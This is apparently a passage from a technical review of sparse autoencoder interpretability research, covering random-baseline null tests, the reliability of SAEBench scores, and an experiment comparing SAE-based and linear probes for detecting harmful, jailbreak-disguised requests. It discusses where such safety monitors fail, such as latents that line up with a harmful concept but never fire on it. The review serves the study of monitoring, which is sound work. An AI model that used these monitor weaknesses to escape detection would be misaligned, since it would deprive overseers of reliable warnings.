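An SAE is also at a disadvantage compared with the method in the estimate, because its encoder computes each latent from one linear projection and a threshold. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features of similar strength cause interference of about 0.45 times the strength of one feature. If the threshold is half a feature's strength, a detector that projects onto the feature's own direction would falsely detect an absent feature about one time in eight. Over 3,200 features, that makes about 400 false detections per activation, compared with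 20 active features. The interference in SynthSAEBench is about half as large relative to a feature's strength.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with a million concepts, 100 of them active, a purely linear readout needs about 20,000 dimensions, while a method that solves each activation from scratch needs about 920. The second estimate uses a constant of 1, and the rule above uses 2, which gives about 1,840. Gemma-2-2B, a small Gemma 2 model, has 2,304 dimensions.

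However, these estimates all assume that the feature directions are known when reading activations. An SAE has to learn the directions, which can be harder or easier. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in 100 dimensions, although the rule requires 200. This is possible because interference partly averages out over many examples. If each feature is active in one of every 160 activations, a million activations contain over 6,000 examples of each. So crowding doesn't make the directions impossible to learn, and the objection is convincing only for rare features.

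The learned directions also seem to be the main weakness of SAEs in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' synthetic experiments, which tested SAEs on new combinations of familiar features. The results stayed poor when they kept the SAE's directions but replaced its encoder with an algorithm that solves for each activation's features from scratch. The same algorithm recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale they tried when it was given the true directions.

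### Freezing parts of an SAE at random values

For their test on real language models, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines. In the frozen decoder, each latent keeps its random starting direction, and the SAE learns only when to use it. In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the frozen encoder, the random direction used to compute each latent from the activation stays fixed, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

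They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Meta's Llama-3-8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The team's headline comparison puts a baseline's score next to that of a fully trained SAE:

- 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, which is how well a language model can predict from a short description whether a latent fires on a text.
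- 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most informative latent.
- 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan but leave its other beliefs about Paris alone.

The baselines' latents can look convincing. One responded to expressions about future events and deadlines, and another to words for kindness and other good qualities in people.

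This comparison is a null test, like the placebo group in a drug trial, which shows how much patients improve without the drug. If an SAE with random parts gets an interpretability score of 0.87, then a score of 0.90 is poor evidence that training found the model's features. The trained SAE may still have found them, since similar scores don't prove that the two SAEs are the same. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They were harsher in the first version's abstract, where they concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they conclude only that current metrics aren't enough to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

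### How close the baselines really come

The headline scores make the match look closer than it is, because they come from different baselines. The 0.69 for probing belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing to the soft-frozen one. These are the full results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 latents active on average:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
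|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE in every column. With five latents, the best baseline misclassifies about 20% of examples and the trained SAE about 15%. Across all models, layers and baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so some of the gaps that weren't significant may still be real. On editing, none of the soft-frozen decoder's six comparisons with the trained SAE showed a significant gap.

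However, some of the near-ties on editing come from a weakness in the score. It averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. One of the frozen decoders on Llama explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy at chance (0.500), but it still scored 0.485 on editing. Every SAE on Llama and on the later Gemma layer scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones. Even the trained SAEs seem barely able to edit anything in those two settings, so it means little that the baselines did about as well, and only layer 12 of Gemma gives a useful comparison.

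The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. An SAE with a frozen decoder still trains its whole encoder, and probing and interpretability scores depend only on when latents fire. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* demonstrates this by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. The interpretability score stayed at 0.790 and probing accuracy with five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857, so neither score measures whether the decoder directions are right. When Chanin made both the encoder and the decoder random, probing accuracy fell to 0.744, interpretability to 0.694 and the editing score from 0.697 to 0.291. The usual scores can therefore be used to distinguish a trained SAE from an entirely random one, though a probing accuracy of 0.744 is high enough that someone might mistake the random one for a weak but working SAE.

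The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than a cosine of 0.8 seems to imply. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of aligning fully with a given feature, but many latents could still align partially.

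Their follow-up suggests that partial alignment matters for editing. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 when they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, but it fell to 0.56 when they froze the directions completely. A small amount of learned movement therefore raised the score by about 0.12, which is hard to explain if the directions are no more useful than random ones. The single-latent probing score barely changed, as expected, since it doesn't depend on the decoder.

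Insufficient training might also keep directions close to random. Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen baseline after noticing that an ordinary SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 within 5% of its training, while most of its directions had hardly moved. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that this is typical of early training. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but SAEs with different random starts kept converging towards the same directions for more than 1,000 epochs. In the language model Pythia-410M, this agreement eventually reached more than four times the level expected for random directions. Stopping training when reconstruction levels off may therefore be much too early. It is unclear whether this applies to Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison,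 where the ordinary SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens.

Another null test randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models with random weights. The latents were about as interpretable as those from trained models, and other quality scores were broadly similar. A random model still receives real text, so its activations probably preserve patterns from that text. An interpretable latent may therefore reflect a pattern in the text that the model never learned to use.

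### Whether near-random directions could still be useful

A large set of random directions keeps most of the information in an activation, and a classifier can combine many of them. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares SAE features with random directions for predicting the outcomes of clinical trials. A classifier using SAE features was 1.8 percentage points more accurate than one using random directions at predicting whether a trial would be completed, but the uncertainty range was −1.2 to 4.9, so there may be no difference. SAE features had a much larger advantage when used individually. For each of a list of trial attributes, the researchers picked the SAE feature and the random direction that detected it best. The SAE features averaged an F1 of 0.40 and the random directions 0.22. SAE features scored above 0.5 on 58 attributes, compared with 19 for random directions.

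For monitoring, random directions might work nearly as well as an SAE if the classifier can use many of them, though a linear probe requires neither. Training the SAE matters more for auditing, because an auditor reads latents one at a time.

Trained SAEs also clearly outperform random encoders on some tasks that depend on which latents fire together. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matched items, such as formal mathematical statements, by comparing their active latents and giving rare ones more weight. A trained SAE beat a random encoder with the same number of latents and the same sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons, and tied in the other. This shows that training adds something useful, but not that the latents are the model's true features.

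A harder requirement is that different training runs find the same features. Li tested this on models that process images in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026). Li removed one SAE feature from a model's activations and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with the most similar feature from an SAE trained from a different random start. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE.

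When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, no pair passed. Random directions had almost no chance of passing, since the test practically requires the two directions to be nearly parallel, so the pass rates for trained SAEs are more informative. Even in the best setting, 30% of the features had no counterpart in the other SAE that did nearly the same thing, so an auditor who finds a suspicious latent can't assume that another training run would produce it again.

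## Testing the standard benchmark scores against known features

Researchers usually score SAEs for real language models with SAEBench, whose tasks have known answers. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on two small language models. When Karvonen and colleagues released a first version of the benchmark in December 2024, they called performance on downstream tasks "a robust signal of usefulness".

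In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin, who had worked on both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, tested how reliable these scores are. For part of the audit, he built versions of the SAEBench tasks from SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, so he could compare an SAE's score on a task with how well it had recovered the planted features. This is the closest existing measurement of whether SAEs that recover features better also do better on tasks.

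### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench has eight scores. One measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. Another measures absorption, and a third measures whether changing some latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology from the model. Chanin's audit focuses on the other five.

Sparse probing uses 35 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a product review is positive. For each question, it finds the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between the "yes" and "no" texts and trains a linear classifier on only those latents. A newer variant, sae-probes, does the same with 113 datasets.

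Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether an SAE keeps two concepts apart. Take short biographies of professors and nurses, and train a classifier to tell the professions apart using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier will learn to rely partly on gender, so it will make mistakes on female professors and male nurses. SCR then sets to zero the $N$ latents most closely associated with gender. If those latents represent gender and nothing else, the classifier should get better at recognising professions. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

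$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. If the biased classifier has an accuracy of 70%, the clean one has 95%, and removing the latents raises the biased one to 80%, SCR is 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as five professions. It removes the $N$ latents that matter most for one class, say dentists, and measures how much accuracy each classifier loses. The score is the average loss for the targeted class minus the average loss for the others. If the dentist classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score for dentists is 0.15. Karvonen and colleagues present their main SCR and TPP results with 20 latents removed, while Chanin treats 10 as the standard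 setting.

Automated interpretation, the interpretability score from the previous section, gives a language model a latent's description and has it predict which of 14 texts make the latent fire. Ten of the texts are random. If the latent rarely fires on random text, a model that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time, so only scores well above 0.71 are informative. The entirely random SAE in the previous section scored 0.694.

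RAVEL is the editing test from the previous section. For example, it copies some of the latent values for "Tokyo" onto "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan.

Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight scores at the usual levels of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counted this ranking as evidence that SynthSAEBench behaves like a real model. SCR and TPP are two of the five scores, so this evidence is weaker if they are unreliable.

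### How much the scores depend on the random seed

Every SAEBench score involves some random choices, such as which texts to use. To measure their effect, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, using a different random seed each time. Any change in the score was therefore noise.

He turned the results into a rule for comparing two SAEs. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a score over the five seeds. If you test each SAE once, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. For 95% confidence one would normally multiply this by 1.96, but five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the right multiplier is 2.78. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

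$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For SCR with 10 latents removed, $s$ is 0.008, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.031. If one SAE scores 0.17 and another 0.19, a single run of each can't show which is better. If the second scores 0.21 instead, it is probably better. Testing each SAE with five seeds and comparing the averages would lower the smallest reliable difference to about 0.012.

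| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score, so one run can't show that this SAE, one of the most widely used, is better than an SAE that scores zero. Removing 20 latents, as Karvonen and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem, because the average score is then 0.045 and the smallest reliable difference is about 0.063.

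This rule covers only noise in the test, but someone comparing two designs also has to allow for luck in training the SAEs. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, three times each, and calculated 34 scores for them. Only seven scores differed between versions by clearly more than the noise. Four of these were basic measures such as explained variance, and the others were RAVEL's overall score and two settings of sae-probes. With SCR and TPP at 10 latents, a different version came first in each of the three rounds of training, which would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random. A researcher who trained each version once could therefore easily have picked a winner by luck.

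### How the scores change during training

Chanin expected a good score to rise as an SAE trains. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them repeatedly during training. Sparse probing, automated interpretation and the overall RAVEL score rose. For all four SAEs, TPP rose when it removed 10 latents or fewer but fell when it removed 50 or more. SCR at 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. These are large declines for a score that was between 0.12 and 0.29 on the four public SAEs he tested.

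*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) introduced SCR and TPP, and reports that SCR improved during training. Its SAEs gained about 85% of their score in the first 20 million tokens. Chanin's trends exclude the first 100 million tokens, so SCR may well rise quickly at first and then slowly decline.

Chanin takes the decline as a sign that SCR and TPP are faulty. That is plausible, but an SAE's features could also get worse late in training, for example through absorption, and scores on a good test of whether latents keep concepts apart should then fall. On a real model, we can't tell which explanation is right.

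### Comparing the scores with true recovery

Chanin could compare the scores directly with recovery on artificial activations. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on SynthSAEBench data, using the five designs described earlier at seven levels of L0. He also built a perfect SAE, which he calls an oracle. It has the true directions of the 4,096 most frequent features and returns their exact strengths, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. As controls, he included three broken SAEs, two with random weights and one with shuffled decoder directions.

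The artificial activations have no text, so the tasks had to be about the planted features. For sparse probing, Chanin wrote 92 yes-or-no questions. Some are about a single feature, such as whether feature 1,347 is active. Others are about a combination of two or three, because a human concept may cover several features. For example, a model might represent the letter L with one feature for the capital and another for the lowercase. For TPP, he used groups of four sibling features in place of professions. For SCR, he used pairs of features that can be active together, in place of profession and gender.

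He then ranked the 35 trained SAEs by their score on a task and by their true recovery, and measured how well the two rankings agree with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of SAEs and $d$ is the difference between an SAE's two ranks. $\rho$ is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if four SAEs rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th on recovery, and 2nd, 1st, 4th and 3rd on a task, $\rho$ is 0.6.

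| Task | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single feature, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single feature, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combination, 1 latent | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combination, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
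| SCR, 100 latents removed | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

(All the features in these tasks are among the 4,096 most frequent.)

Sparse probing tracks MCC best, with a correlation of up to 0.87. But the 35 SAEs come from only five designs, which differ a lot in how well they recover features, so the correlation shows only that sparse probing can separate a poor design from a good one. The experiment with four similar Matryoshka SAEs suggests that sparse probing often can't detect a small improvement.

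With 10 latents removed, TPP has almost no correlation with MCC. Chanin also ran TPP on rarer features, which should have no latents of their own in the SAEs. A good measure of an SAE's latents should be uninformative for these features, but TPP's correlation with MCC rose to 0.42, and to 0.75 with 100 latents removed. He suspects that TPP responds to how an SAE mixes features together.

With 10 latents removed, SCR has a correlation of 0.65 with MCC, which looks acceptable, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle, even though no SAE could recover the features better than the oracle does. With 50 or more latents removed, SAEs that recovered the features better tended to score lower.

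The number of latents removed may explain this. In a perfect SAE, a single latent represents the unwanted feature, so removing ten latents removes nine others, and removing 500 could easily remove the feature that the classifier is supposed to use. In a worse SAE, each feature is spread over many latents, so removing the same number may do less damage. Chanin did not test this explanation.

SCR is also sensitive to details that should not matter much. Training its classifier in batches of 64 examples instead of 16 lowered the correlation with MCC from 0.79 to 0.54 in a comparison that included the oracle and the broken SAEs. On three modified versions of SynthSAEBench, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Chanin considers this range too large to be noise, but each of those figures comes from only five trained SAEs. With so few, two unrelated rankings would often have a correlation of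 0.5 or more in either direction.

He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The evidence against TPP is strong, and so is the evidence against SCR when it removes many latents. The case against SCR is weaker at 10 or 20 latents, where its correlation with MCC is still positive. Some researchers still use both metrics. For example, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) uses them and removes up to 100 latents.

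### Directions and firing

None of the correlations with F1 is above 0.52, even for sparse probing. Chanin counts a score as valid if it tracks either MCC or F1, since they measure different aspects of quality. For monitoring, though, F1 is usually more relevant, because an engineer using a latent as an alarm needs it to fire at the right times, and a nearly correct direction doesn't guarantee that.

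The gap between sparse probing and F1 scores probably comes from their different thresholds. F1 counts a latent as firing whenever its value is above zero, so every weak, mistaken activation lowers precision. A probe learns its own threshold and can ignore weak activations. An SAE whose latents fire too often can therefore do well on sparse probing but badly on F1.

It is more surprising that sparse probing tracks MCC at all, since MCC depends only on the decoder's directions and a probe doesn't use the decoder. The encoder and decoder seem to improve together in ordinary training.

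A latent can have the right direction and never fire for its feature. Suppose a model represents two features by opposite directions, $w$ and $-w$. A latent with direction $w$ matches both perfectly if the score ignores the sign, but it fires only for the first feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found such cases in a small artificial network that compressed features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 features well, and Bal's best SAE had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.9 for each. For two of these features, that latent never fired when the feature was present. In a poorer SAE, this was true of 17 of the 22.

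MCC also ignores the sign, although it never pairs one latent with two features. The problem should be rare on SynthSAEBench, where even the closest directions have a cosine of only about 0.15. Nobody knows how common opposite pairs are in large language models. In such a model, an investigator could find a latent that lines up with a harmful concept, and even use it to change the model's behaviour, but get no warning from it when the concept appears.

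### Solving a task with imperfect features

The audit's most important practical result is that an SAE can do well on a task without recovering the features well. When a probe used 16 latents to detect a single planted feature, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost all of the 35 SAEs, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEs with poor recovery did almost as well on this task as those with the best recovery.

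This is possible because the probe can combine latents. If absorption makes the "dog" latent miss retrievers, a probe that also uses the retriever latent will find all the dogs anyway.

An SAE designer could therefore raise MCC from 0.6 to 0.75 without making the SAE noticeably more useful for this kind of detection. SAEs with mediocre synthetic scores might also be good enough for some jobs. Conversely, high probing accuracy on a real model is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's features.

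Recovery matters more when the probe can use only one latent. The correlation with MCC on single features is 0.70 with one latent and 0.49 with 16. An auditor who reads latents one at a time is in a similar position, because nobody has combined the right latents for them in advance. Better recovery may therefore help with auditing even where it makes no difference to monitoring, though Chanin's tasks specify which feature to look for, which an auditor would have to work out.

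A detector with an accuracy of 0.99 on these tasks can also produce mostly false alarms when used as a monitor, because the feature is present in about half of the task examples, whereas a monitor usually looks for something rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a detector that is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless requests catches 99 of the harmful ones but raises 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. Two SAEs that both reach 0.99 on balanced data could differ a great deal in false alarms. A test in which the feature appears at a realistic rate might therefore show a benefit from better recovery that these tasks can't.

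### How far the results extend

All of these correlations come from artificial tasks. Each answer depends on one planted feature or a simple combination of two or three, and the test data comes from the same generator as the training data. Neither condition is likely to hold for harmful requests, because harmful intent may not correspond to any small set of features and attackers can word their requests in ways the developers never saw. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that synthetic tests establish recovery only for the generator the experimenter chose. Chanin's audit shows that recovery and task performance can be related, but it contains no safety task.

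Chanin could not use SynthSAEBench to check two of the SAEBench scores against true features, because automated interpretation needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model.

Some evidence on automated interpretation comes from real models. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's interpretation score with how well its latents worked for steering. Steering means pushing the model's activations along a latent's direction to change what it writes. A language model judged whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

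The rank correlation was about 0.30 on a different measure, Kendall's tau. If you pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with the higher interpretation score is better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was stronger for SAEs with few active latents (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and disappeared for those with many. It also disappeared when Wang and colleagues used only the latents that had the largest effect on the model's predictions. Someone who wanted to steer a model would choose these latents, so a high interpretation score is little help in finding a good SAE for steering.

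## Detecting harmful intent: sparse autoencoders against linear probes

In March 2025, more than a year before Chanin's audit, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment comparing SAEs with linear probes on a real safety task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat model. The linear probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from their training data. Probes built on SAE latents did worse, especially on those unfamiliar requests, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage.

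### Why the team chose this task

The team had put a lot of work into SAEs, including Gemma Scope, but without known features they couldn't tell how well SAEs worked, so they looked for practical evidence. They reasoned that if SAEs will ever help with ambitious goals, such as finding out whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, SAEs should already make some simpler job easier. The job had to have an objective score, matter to people outside interpretability research, and give SAEs a realistic chance of beating existing tools.

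They thought this chance was best in out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, which use data of a different kind from the training data. An activation in Gemma 2 9B, the model they studied, has 3,584 numbers, and a linear probe gives a weight to each. With that many weights, the probe can pick up weak cues that match the label only by accident. If the harmful training examples happen to be shorter than the harmless ones, the probe may learn to rely partly on length and then miss some long harmful requests. A k-sparse probe can use only a few SAE latents. If latents stand for concepts such as danger or violence, the few that best predict the label should be the relevant ones, and the probe should still work when the accidental cues change.

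### Disguised requests and harmless look-alikes

Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing models' safeguards, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

They then made both classes harder to recognise. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. They also made harmless prompts that contain the text of a harmful request but only ask the model to do a simple language exercise on it. A detector that reacts to alarming words would wrongly flag these.

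This gave the team 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kind. The 3,850 OOD examples came from other sources: AdvBench (a second collection of harmful requests), a benchmark of prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and an internal set of chat data. Four kinds of jailbreak and two kinds of look-alike appeared in training, and two more kinds of each appeared only in the OOD set. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, they trained on the weaker ones, which made the OOD test harder.

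### The probes

All the probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. An SAE produces a value $z_i(t)$ for each latent $i$ at every token $t$, but a probe needs a single value per latent for the whole prompt. The team mostly used the highest one:

$$m_i = \max_t z_i(t)$$

They also tried reading only the token that marks the end of the user's turn. This worked about as well, probably because the model gathers information about the request there.

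They compared three kinds of probe. The first was an ordinary linear probe on the activations. The second was a k-sparse probe, which used between 1 and 50 latents. To choose the latents, the team either took those with the largest difference in average activity, as SAEBench does, or fitted a classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero and kept the latents with nonzero weights. Both methods gave similar results. The third was a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It helps to test whether the SAE preserves the relevant information, though nobody would use it in practice.

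After disappointing early results, the team worried that their SAEs were a poor fit for the task. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations with the model. The team trained some SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others on it. Both approaches helped about equally, so for the main comparison the team used the fine-tuned SAEs, which were quicker to train.

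### Results

Smith and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If you pick one harmful and one harmless prompt at random, AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the harmful one the higher score $s$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac12 P(s_{\text{harmful}} = s_{\text{harmless}})$$

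Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, only 0.4 and 0.5 are in the wrong order, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

The linear probe reached 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Single SAE latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap, although in some cases the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the linear probe.

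Probes on several latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on the validation set, but they transferred less well to the OOD set. The team had predicted the opposite. The post is inconsistent about how many latents were needed. Its summary says that fitting the training data took about 20 latents and calls the OOD results "distinctly worse", while its body says that five or more latents generally leave only a small gap to the linear probe.

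The probes on reconstructions show a similar pattern. This table gives the loss in performance, presumably in AUROC, from probing the reconstruction instead of the activation:

| SAE | Training | Test | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The losses on familiar data are negligible, but the loss of 0.048 in AUROC on the OOD set could matter a great deal in a monitor. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, and the monitor is allowed to flag 1% of harmless prompts. It would catch about 98% of harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.999, but about half with an AUROC of 0.951.

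### Finding accidental cues in the data

The SAEs proved more useful for checking the dataset. In an early version of the experiment, the team looked at the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, and one seemed to respond to question marks. They then found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions, so a probe could score well just by detecting questions. They also found accidental differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them by giving both datasets the same format.

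The question-mark latent was easy to spot because a person can inspect latents one at a time, whereas a linear probe is a single long list of weights. The team weren't sure they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone without reading through the data. But an SAE may not be necessary to find such problems, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found accidental cues about as well with simpler tools.

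The cleaning also helped the linear probes. Without it, they would presumably have learned the same accidental cues and done worse on the OOD set. The SAEs therefore contributed to the score of 0.999, and the comparison understates their value for building a detector from poor data. Because the cues come from the data, not the model, an SAE for a small open model could also help clean the training data for probes on a larger one.

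The same episode weakens the argument for sparse probes. The question-mark latent was apparently easy to interpret, and it was one of the best single predictors in the training data, so a probe limited to a few latents could easily have included it.

### Four possible explanations

Smith and colleagues suggest four reasons for the SAE probes' poor OOD performance, and suspect a mixture of them:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it.
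- It may be a simple combination, but the SAE may have learned the relevant features badly.
- The SAE may have no latents for some of the relevant directions, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
- The SAE may represent accidental cues as well as it represents the real ones, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

A concept spread over many features would defeat a sparse probe even if the SAE were perfect. Suppose there are $m$ equally common kinds of harmful request, such as fraud or violence, and each has its own latent that fires only on requests of that kind. A probe that uses $k$ of these latents ranks the requests it covers above every harmless prompt, but can't tell the others from harmless ones. Its AUROC is

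$$\frac{k}{m} + \frac12\left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right)$$

With 20 kinds, one latent gives 0.525, five give 0.625 and all 20 give 1. If five latents were nearly enough, as the body of the post suggests, harmful intent can't have been spread that thinly across latents in the team's data. Some related concepts also seem to need few latents. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) detected harassment competitively with ten of an SAE's roughly 500,000 latents when they had plenty of labelled examples.

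Smith and colleagues also considered that "harmful intent" might be a vague category that depends on the labelers' values. If so, it is surprising that a linear probe trained on one set of labels worked so well on labels from other sources.

The fine-tuning results show that the SAEs caused at least part of the gap. Fine-tuning changes the SAE but not the model or the model's representation of harmful intent. If the only problem were that the concept is spread over many features, fine-tuning probably couldn't have closed half the gap. It is less clear what would close the other half. The team tried resetting some latents so they could learn new features, and adding the probe's prompts to the fine-tuning data. Neither made a significant difference, although the measurements were noisy.

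The reconstruction results also point to a fault in the SAEs. A linear probe with weights $v$ and offset $t$, applied to the reconstruction $\hat{a} = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$, computes

$$v \cdot \hat{a} + t = (v \cdot c + t) + \sum_i z_i\,(v \cdot d_i)$$

A probe trained on SAE reconstructions can use every active latent at once, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain its weaker out-of-distribution (OOD) performance. Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. Another possibility is that the information survives but is harder to use, so the probe relies more on cues that don't transfer. One could test this by training a new probe on reconstructions of the OOD prompts. If it reached 0.999 on other prompts of the same kind, the information must have survived.

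There is also evidence that SAEs represent accidental cues well. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and then retrained them with one dataset left out at a time. For each latent $j$, he compared its weight $w_j$ in the full classifier with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ was missing:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

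If a latent's weight falls from 2 to 0.2 when one collection of emails is left out, $r_j$ is at most 0.1, and the latent was mostly useful for recognising those emails. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important latents were shortcuts like this one. A classifier also identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy from SAE latents and 89% from raw activations.

This shows that a probe could have used such cues, but not that they caused its mistakes. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the earlier study found no causal link between the shortcuts and the drop in performance on new datasets.

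### Which problems better feature recovery could fix

An SAE design may score better on a synthetic benchmark because its latents match the true features more closely. If that closer match carries over to real models, the design should help with features that the SAE learned badly. It could also help with features the SAE missed, but only if the benchmark penalises missing features, and the average F1 in SynthSAEBench does not. This matters because most designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* missed many features when some were rare.

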